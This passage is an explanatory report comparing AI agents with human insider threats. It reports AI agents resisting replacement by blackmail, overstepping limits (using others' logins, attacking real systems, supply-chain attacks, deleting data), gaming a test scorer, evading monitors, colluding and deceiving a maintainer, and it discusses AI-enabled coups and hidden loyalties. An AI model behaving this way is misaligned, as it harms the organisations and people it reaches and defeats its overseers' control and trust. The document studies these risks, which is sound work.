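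This access can also outlast the need for it. An agent may keep the same permissions after its creator changes jobs, and the connections that employees approve by clicking "allow" stay open until someone revokes them. In 2025, outside attackers stole the digital keys that companies had given to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used its trusted access to take data from hundreds of those companies.

Least privilege would reduce this risk, and security specialists increasingly want to apply it to agents. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements, and better systems for controlling agents' permissions came third in importance. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that could profit from such systems. On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia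 and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting agents carefully, according to Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*.

Agents can do damage faster because a company can run many of them at once. In the earlier example of 2,000,000 customer records, access replaced time as the main limit once the copying rate reached 25,000 records an hour. Three agents that each copied 10,000 records an hour would together exceed that rate.

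Some companies already run far more than three agents. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If that number ran around the clock, they would work about 5 million hours a week, the same as 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. This compares only hours, and an agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person. The figure also covers ordinary use and doesn't measure how many agents cause harm.

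An agent can use the whole window because it works without rest. If it starts copying files at 6 p.m. on Friday, it has 63 hours before the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, which is more than a person's working week. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that most existing controls assume an AI system runs briefly, does a narrow task or has a person supervising it.

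An agent also has to stay on course long enough to finish a complicated scheme. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test by the research organisation METR in which one model, Claude Mythos Preview, managed tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours.

Agents might also gain more time to do damage by avoiding detection. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, because AI systems can take in more information and are better at spotting patterns in it. They acknowledge that few real examples have become public.

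Finally, one agent can combine skills that are normally spread across different employees. If a scheme needs both a database administrator's scripts and an accounts clerk's knowledge of payment checks, the two have to trust each other. An agent with access to both systems might write the script, create a convincing invoice and answer the supplier's emails. Lazer and colleagues also describe a coordinating agent that divides a task among specialised agents with a shared memory. These agents work as a team but have no reason to quarrel over money or confess to the police, as human accomplices might.

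### One model, many copies

Copies of one AI model largely share the same character, unlike human employees. If a company has 1,000 employees, and each independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, it should expect about ten malicious employees. The number will usually be between 4 and 16, and almost never more than 30.

Now suppose the company replaces its employees with 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that something in the model's training makes it misuse its access when it can. If one copy would do this, they all would, so the company has a 99% chance of having no malicious agents and a 1% chance of having 1,000. The average number of malicious agents is still ten, but the worst case is a hundred times larger.

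| | 1,000 independent employees | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number malicious | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is malicious | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that all are malicious | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance that two people or agents who check a payment are both malicious | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The last row matters for separation of duties. A second employee makes it a hundred times less likely that everyone who handles a payment is malicious, but a second copy of the same model does not reduce that chance, though it might still catch an accidental mistake. The same problem arises if a company uses one model both to do the work and to monitor it.

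Real copies differ in their instructions, tasks and memories, but even a partly shared risk removes most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose half of the 1% risk comes from the model itself and half from each copy's particular circumstances. The chance that both checkers are malicious is then about 1 in 200, which is still 50 times higher than with independent employees. A company could use models from two developers, though the models might share some faults if the developers trained them on similar data.

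Shared dispositions also make the risk harder to estimate. An employer with 1,000 staff can learn from experience roughly how many steal each year, and can insure against the losses. When all the agents run on one model, the 1% describes uncertainty about a single product, and ten years without incidents from earlier models may be weak evidence about the next one.

Copies of a model can also share a weakness that an outsider exploits. A forged message that deceives one payroll clerk might not deceive the next, but a message that deceives one copy could well deceive hundreds of others the same morning.

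However, testing works much better on copies of an AI agent than on people. Interviewing one employee reveals almost nothing about the others, but a fault found in one copy is a reason to withdraw every copy, and a successful repair fixes them all.

### Harm that needs other people's help

A person who wants to do something very harmful usually needs help from others, any of whom could refuse or report it. Suppose a finance director wants to invent $50 million of sales and needs 20 employees to write contracts, enter invoices and deal with auditors. If each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting the plan, the chance that all 20 go along with it is 12%. If obedient AI agents do the work of 18 of them, the director needs just two people, and the chance rises to 81%.

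The 10% figure is invented, but employees' tips exposed many of the real frauds in ACFE's survey. A finance department that kept only a few employees would lose many of the people who might notice a fraud.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this argument to governments in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society. Advanced AI could let a leader replace these people with systems that obey only that leader.

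In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Davidson explains how coups work without AI. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince each soldier that the rest of the army already supports them, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if the others stay silent. But the new rulers still need the public's cooperation afterwards. In Ghana, he says, widespread dissatisfaction led the military to hand power back to a more democratic government.

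AI could weaken the checks that soldiers and civil servants place on rulers. American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would struggle to get their help in a coup. Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program military robots simply to obey the president. If AI systems could do the work of striking civil servants, a strike would no longer force the rulers to give way.

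The loyalty could also be secret. Davidson and his colleagues describe a chief executive who tells AI systems to build the next generation of models with a hidden loyalty to that executive, and has each generation pass it to the next. Armies and ministries might then adopt the models without knowing about the loyalty. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems were as diverse as people. Davidson replied that 10% of the systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a crisis.

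The scenario depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development and strategic planning, so it describes a possible future, not the agents in offices today. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. It makes the narrower claim that this model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption, though disruption is much easier than governing a country.

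*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article on military automation that predates the coup paper, suggests another reason for caution. It criticises futurists for imagining future weapons in present-day wars, when the organisations that fight may change as well. An army that replaced its soldiers with robots might also introduce new checks, such as requiring several officers to authorise any use of the robots inside the country.

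One reader of the coup paper's summary on the discussion site LessWrong objected that leaders could use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another feared that hackers could impersonate a trusted leader, in which case limiting control to a few people would not be enough.

A third dispute was over the summary's claim that preventing coups would be important even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A critic replied that a human coup might then be the better outcome if it prevented an AI takeover. The answer was that a coup could make an AI takeover easier. Most people would oppose the coup, so a leader who used AI to seize power couldn't also rely on them to keep the AI under control.

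One commenter proposed that developers never produce a version of a model that obeys every order, and a reply called this plausible. It would then help that copies of a model share dispositions, because if one copy refused a leader's order, the leader couldn't just look for a more willing copy, the way a corrupt manager might look for a more willing clerk. But the leader could reword the order, split it into harmless-looking steps or use another model.

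In *Law-Following AI*, an article in the Fordham Law Review, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law for their masters. They argue that a government staffed with such agents might carry out unlawful orders that human employees would refuse. They propose designing agents that refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge would benefit. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this extends an old legal assumption that people acting on someone else's behalf still have their own duty to obey the law.

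Human subordinates also have a selfish reason to refuse illegal orders, because they could go to prison. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, AI agents have no innate fear of punishment, which removes a strong check on officials. A built-in refusal to follow illegal orders would have to replace that fear, but it would offer less protection against a leader who first changes the law, as heads of state often do to remove the limits on their power.

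Refusal can also matter when an order is lawful. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm, although protocol required him to report an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI systems could permit such disobedience. A rule to follow the law would not have been enough for Petrov, because he had to recognise that the warning was wrong.

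### Does motive apply to an AI agent?

An AI agent has no debts or grievances over pay, so the usual explanations of why insiders act fit it poorly. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI agents only simulate emotion and experience, and that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms. This may be right about feelings, but it does little to weaken the argument about coups, because a leader needs soldiers to obey, whether or not they feel devoted.

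If a finance director orders an agent to create false invoices, or an outsider deceives it with a forged email, the motive is that person's. It is harder to identify a motive when an agent does harm while carrying out an ordinary task. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut storage costs by 30%, and the agent deletes the backups. Nobody wanted to hurt the company, but it is as exposed to data loss as if a saboteur had deleted them.

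This agent is hard to classify as malicious, careless or manipulated. If nobody had told it to keep the backups, the fault looks like a careless instruction. If it had a rule against deleting them and found a way around it, it resembles an employee who breaks a security rule to get work done, the most common kind of deliberate misuse in Verizon's data. The same question arises about the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, an attack Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

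Many crimes require a guilty mind, or mens rea, such as the intention to steal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that judges can't straightforwardly apply this requirement to AI systems, and that lawmakers may need to change the law. How the requirement applies to AI affects whom a court can punish, but an employer trying to prevent the harm can mostly leave that question open.

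Motive helps an employer judge whether a person is likely to attempt harm. For an agent, the useful equivalents are its assigned goal, its instructions and the behaviour its training rewarded. The company can put the agent in a copy of its storage system, set a rule that conflicts with the cost target, and count how often the agent breaks the rule in 1,000 attempts, which it couldn't do with a clerk. Martin and Mercer report that researchers have found some models acting deceptively and hiding their real capabilities, so the result may still be misleading.

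Employers would also lose some familiar controls. Fair pay and careful handling of grievances might keep a disgruntled administrator from turning to sabotage, but they would have no effect on the agent that deleted the backups. Limits on access would still work, whatever the reason for the harm.

### Why some limits may still hold

Most AI systems can do little to physical objects directly, as Martin and Mercer acknowledge. An agent could have sent Boden's commands to the sewage pumps, but it couldn't have broken the glass over an emergency power button or carried memory cards out of an NSA building. It would have to work through computer-controlled equipment or persuade a person to help. Martin and Mercer expect robots to reduce this limitation.

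Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because no employer could check every action of a human workforce. Anthropic says that an automatic monitor checks every action its internal agents take before it happens. In August 2026 the company analysed more than 1 billion decisions and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that a second system picks out about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review, and that about 50 of the most serious reach a person.

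These figures come from the company itself and don't include how many harmful actions the monitor missed or how many harmless ones it blocked. Other companies may have much poorer records. Markovic notes that when an agent uses an employee's account, the log shows the employee's name, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether the employee or the agent deleted a file.

A company can also remove an agent's access more completely than a person's. An engineer who leaves still remembers when staff test the alarms, whereas the company can delete an agent's stored notes along with its account. If 1,000 agents use the same key, cancelling it stops them all. But the company can only do this to agents it knows about. In Nudge Security's data, agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of the organisations with agents had them on at least two.

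Agents need computing power, which costs money and leaves a billing record. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's publications, includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI models' output is growing much faster than the supply of computing power. A shortage would make it harder to run thousands of extra agents unnoticed, but it would offer less protection against harm that takes one command, such as deleting a database. According to the same list, models that anyone can download are only four months behind the best private ones, so an insider could run a capable model on a computer that the employer doesn't control.

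The comparison between people and agents also changes when people use agents. Snowden and Duronio both used programs to work far faster than they could have by hand, and employees now have much more powerful tools. Anthropic says people who use Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The company studied about 400,000 sessions, partly to find out whether people without coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. If an accounts clerk can do that, the clerk may be able to copy 2 million records with a database administrator's access but without the administrator's skills.

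## Experiments with people and AI models in insider roles

Criminal case files contain almost nothing about honest employees who had the same access as the thieves. Researchers can fill this gap by giving two groups the same files and the same amount of time, telling one group to act as thieves, and comparing what each group does. They can run similar experiments on AI models and repeat them far more often.

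### Employees who played thieves

*Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with 61 employees of the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation. The researchers randomly assigned the participants, who included administrative, technical and managerial staff, to malicious or benign roles.

People in both roles had to imagine they were short of money. In the malicious role, the employee had accepted a better-paid job elsewhere and had to bring along inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign role, the employee was researching a topic for an important team, and excellent work would lead to a promotion and a pay rise. Everyone had 10 hours, spread over seven days, to search the company's internal network and the internet on a monitored laptop. They then handed in a CD of what they had found.

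The researchers told participants that they were testing software against keystroke logging, which records what a person types. They needed a cover story because asking the benign group not to behave maliciously would have revealed the experiment's purpose. The person supervising the participants didn't know the hypotheses either. The researchers excluded a few people who had guessed the purpose or hadn't completed the task properly.

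The malicious group handed in an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the benign group. Malicious participants ran more searches, downloaded as many documents as they could find and usually kept them whole, while benign participants summarised and organised what they read. The malicious group also logged on and off more often and looked for information indirectly, for example in colleagues' shared folders. The benign group showed no significant signs of avoiding the monitoring.

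The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the roles probably caused these differences. But each role combined an intention with a particular task. Someone who has to deliver inside information to a new employer has little reason to summarise it first. An honest employee handing a project over to a successor might also copy every document, and a monitoring program that looked for this pattern would flag that person too.

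Role-play can't show who would decide to steal, because the researchers made that decision for the participants. Nobody in the malicious group risked prison or betrayed a real colleague. The experiment is more useful for studying what people do after deciding, though the deadline may have affected that too. Taking everything at once makes sense for someone with 10 hours, but the financial fraudsters in the 2012 study had good reason to be more patient, and they stole for almost 32 months on average before detection.

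Caputo, Maloof and Stephens (2009), in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets*, call the experiment's results preliminary. MITRE (2024) later compared benign, malicious and "super malicious" participants and found no major differences between the warning signs of remote and office workers. It also concluded that anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour, did not help find insiders. That is surprising after an experiment in which one group took five times as much data as the other. One possible reason is that honest people's work varies so much from week to week that a theft doesn't stand out.

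### Sixteen models in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. The researchers placed each model in a fictional company, gave it only harmless business goals, and let it read sensitive information and send emails without approval.

The researchers then varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) shows the four combinations of these pressures as a grid. It marks no problem where both pressures were absent and potential problems in the other three combinations.

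The best-known scenario involves blackmail, and Anthropic had already used a version of it to test Claude Opus 4. Willison quotes the description of that earlier test in *Agentic Misalignment*, a post on his software blog. The model had access to emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

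In the study of 16 models, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs when faced with both pressures, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. At least some models from every developer harmed the company in some cases when "that was the only way to avoid replacement" or achieve their goals, according to the study as quoted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*.

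That condition makes the choice artificial. The researchers supplied the threat, the secret and the means of using it, and closed off the alternatives. An employee who disagrees with a decision can usually complain to another manager, look for another job or accept it. A rate of 96% therefore describes a model's behavior in a situation built to elicit it, not how often an office agent would meet such a situation.

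The models may also have recognised that the company was fictional. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in less than 7% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, an experiment could make them look safer than they are. But the two groups of runs might also have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model's belief changed its behaviour.

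### Newer models on ordinary tasks

Developers have since replaced the models in the 2025 study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report published with the model in September 2026, gives more recent evidence. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and flagged serious misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many of these flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

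Software security company Socket's post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks (about one in 1,600), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (about one in 740). In one flagged case, GPT-6 Astra found a login that belonged to another service and used it to read workplace messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard. GPT-6 Astra had fewer flags overall but searched for logins more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

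These cases are more like an employee breaking a security rule to get work done than like blackmail. The figures of 96% and 0.06% don't show that insider behaviour fell in a little over a year, because the two tests used different models and most coding tasks contain neither a threat to the model nor a secret to exploit.

OpenAI's count could also be too low. GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to carry out sabotage and avoid detection, it sometimes got past the company's monitors. Some of the fall in flags could come from worse detection. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

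### Attacks from inside a simulated network

Tests of behaviour don't show how much harm a model could do if it tried. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, measures this by telling models to attack simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. The models start with access to the network, so their position is fairly similar to that of an insider trying to exceed their permissions.

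One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

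A newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, this comparison alone is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance almost one time in five. However, the newer version also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

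Both networks were easy targets in some ways, because nobody was defending them and setting off an alarm had no consequences for a model. A real insider who tried the same attack might lose their account after the second step.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

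GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The security officers in the Trellix survey said they took about 15 hours to detect and respond to an insider incident. At that speed, they would have been too late to stop almost half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs, but could have interrupted a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra more than a day before it finished.

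This comparison assumes that the defenders would notice the attack, which the test could not show. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking and switched off some of Windows' built-in protections. An error in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

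The results show that initial access can limit an AI model less than it limits human insiders. Most of the saboteurs in CERT's files had received privileged access when they were hired, but a model that can gain administrative control from a starting point inside a network needs much less access at the beginning.

### What a time horizon measures

AISI compares models over time by the length of the tasks they can do. METR, a research organisation, does the same for software work, and Anthropic cited its result for Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

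A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long an agent can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only five minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours, or it might fail at that task half the time. It may also fail at some tasks that people find quick and easy.

The horizon is much shorter when models must succeed more reliably. AISI requires an 80% success rate on its hacking tasks, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. If that continued, the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year.

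The latest values are unreliable because few tasks are left that the models often fail, and researchers need such tasks to find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its figure of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview means only that the true value is probably above 16 hours.

AISI's hacking suite also has too few long tasks to show how reliable the strongest models are. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited the amount of text it could read and write. But a model that would fail 30% of all tasks of this length would still have about a 12% chance of solving six picked at random. AISI also has few timings of real people on these long tasks, so their lengths are partly guesses.

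Nobody can measure how complicated a scheme an agent can now complete without losing track, so an employer shouldn't rely on that limit to prevent one.

### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, in 122 runs with seven models, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the models took on the live internet in 10 of the runs, aimed at real people and organisations.

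| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

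AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking. It had no system for monitoring the runs live, and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent sometimes did the same when it had everything it needed for a legitimate solution.

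Willison is not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. He is right that AISI removed the main barriers, but this explains how the agents were able to attack more than why they did. The other five models did nothing similar in 44 runs, although they may have been less capable. AISI had asked the agents to break into a simulated network, and its instructions did not call for deceiving a stranger.

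The 10 runs should not count as 10 independent decisions. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Agents in later runs found its instructions and reused accounts it had left.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Slow detection therefore accounted for nearly all of the window (T), and a faster response after discovery would have made little difference. During those three days, an outsider's refusal did more to protect the project than AISI's own controls.

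### A simulation with GPT-6 Astra

After the July incident, AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would behave similarly in a simulation with no access to real targets. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

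AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local parts of the simulation were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on targets outside those parts, so a company can't rely on clearer instructions to limit access, though they are worth giving.

GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Separation of duties fails in a similar way when a manager approves every request without reading it. A person answering "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but AISI did not test this.

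The results seem to contradict OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be true, because the tests put the models in very different situations. A model might break fewer rules in routine coding and still go further when given a difficult hacking task and no filters. Skill could also explain part of the gap, since a less capable model may try an attack and fail to complete it.

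According to AISI, the main weakness of its test is that models may notice signs of a simulation. They might attack more freely if they think nobody can get hurt, or hold back if they suspect a safety test. After reviewing the transcripts, AISI concluded only that the same behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

### Four rates for one model

Several of these tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rate of misconduct varied widely between them. In AISI's hacking evaluations, every model sometimes tried to cheat by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports how often GPT-5.6 Sol did this.

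| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted as misconduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | A serious flag | 0.13 per 100 tasks |
| AISI's live-internet runs, July 2026 | An unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 3% of runs (1 of 35) |
| AISI's simulation, September 2026 | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs |
| AISI's hacking evaluations | An attempt to cheat | 12.6% of tests |

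The highest rate is almost a hundred times the lowest, although the model is the same. The tests differed in the task the model was given, which safeguards were on and how bad an action had to be to count. An employer therefore could not estimate the risk from an agent that sorts invoices by choosing one of these figures or averaging them.

An employer can learn even less about conduct from the cyber ranges, because AISI instructed the models to attack. Finishing a 32-step attack under those instructions is evidence only of ability. Similarly, MITRE's volunteers showed how people collect documents when told to act as thieves.

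An employer would need different evidence to estimate how often its own agents misuse their access. It could count their tasks over several months, with its normal permissions and safeguards in place, and have people check a random sample of the records as well as those the monitoring system flags. If the rate were one serious case in 1,600 tasks, people checking 100 random records would find no serious cases about 94% of the time, so the sample would need to include thousands of records.

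## Incidents involving AI agents with legitimate access

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. A month later, other AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In each case, a company had given the agent the means to do a job, and nobody had told it to do harm.

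### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer with tools for writing and running code. The agents could install software from a shared internal store, but OpenAI had not meant them to reach the internet or contact each other. It had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking so that the test would measure everything the models could do.

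Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw in the program couldn't be used the way the task required. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a message in the shared store asking for help. Other agents found it, and within hours more than 50 of them were exchanging messages.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

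| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents set up the message board and reach the internet |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' logins exposed online and shares them |
| 11 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
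| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 | OpenAI connects them with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The agents went from access to one server to administrator-level access on several groups of servers in under 13 hours, less than the 15-hour detection and response time in the Trellix survey. Altogether, they ran code on 41 data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

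The damage was much smaller than this access would have allowed. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other people download, but it had to rebuild servers, replace passwords and keys, and hire outside investigators.

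Hugging Face's records of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, which would take a person about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to read at one a minute. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how the company used AI models to do this work in hours. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a freely available model on its own computers. OpenAI's agents had no such safeguards to slow them down.

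Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

### Insiders at OpenAI, outsiders at Hugging Face

The agents were insiders at OpenAI, which had given them computers and a shared login for the software store. Hugging Face had never given them access, so they were outsiders there. They got in by using other people's logins and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's software.

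The reach (V) of an agent that is good at hacking depends on what it can break into from its starting point, including other organisations' systems. A list of everything OpenAI had allowed the agents to use would have included sandboxes and software packages, but none of Hugging Face's servers. Official lists similarly omitted Vitek Boden's access to sewage pumps.

OpenAI, which ran the agents, could have cut off their computers at any time but didn't know about the attack. Hugging Face could only block access to its own systems, which it did a week before OpenAI identified the attackers. Hugging Face's controls therefore did more to end the attack than OpenAI's. Chance may also have helped, because a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

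### What the agents were after

METR analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and concluded that the agents' main aim was to understand how the scoring program worked. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported, in late July, that the agents went through Hugging Face's datasets to find the answers to their test.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check whether an agent had obtained its flag in the intended way. They were looking for other people's test runs on Hugging Face that might show how this check worked.

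OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents did not improve their scores by attacking Hugging Face. They broke into Hugging Face because they were mistaken about their own test.

OpenAI still describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause of the attack. The two explanations are compatible, because agents were already asking for test material on 8 July, and by 10 July most of the messages were about tricking the scorer. METR's finding better explains why agents carried on after they had their flags.

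The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to start the attack. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. OpenAI found that the attack came mainly from agents that spent unusually high effort on reasoning, and that these agents rarely gave up. An employer might prevent some similar cases by giving agents a way to report that a task can't be done and rewarding them for using it correctly.

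### How the agents worked together

In the simple model of collusion, each extra person makes exposure more likely. Having hundreds of agents take part did not have that effect. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, and OpenAI learned of its agents' activity from a monitoring alert. If 533 human employees had known about the attack, and each had independently had a 1% chance of telling a manager, the chance of none of them doing so would have been about 0.5%.

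Most of the agents ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. This fits the earlier argument that copies of a model share dispositions. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part, so a company could not rely on mixing two of a developer's models to prevent collusion.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Separation of duties would have failed here, because the second agent pushed the first to continue.

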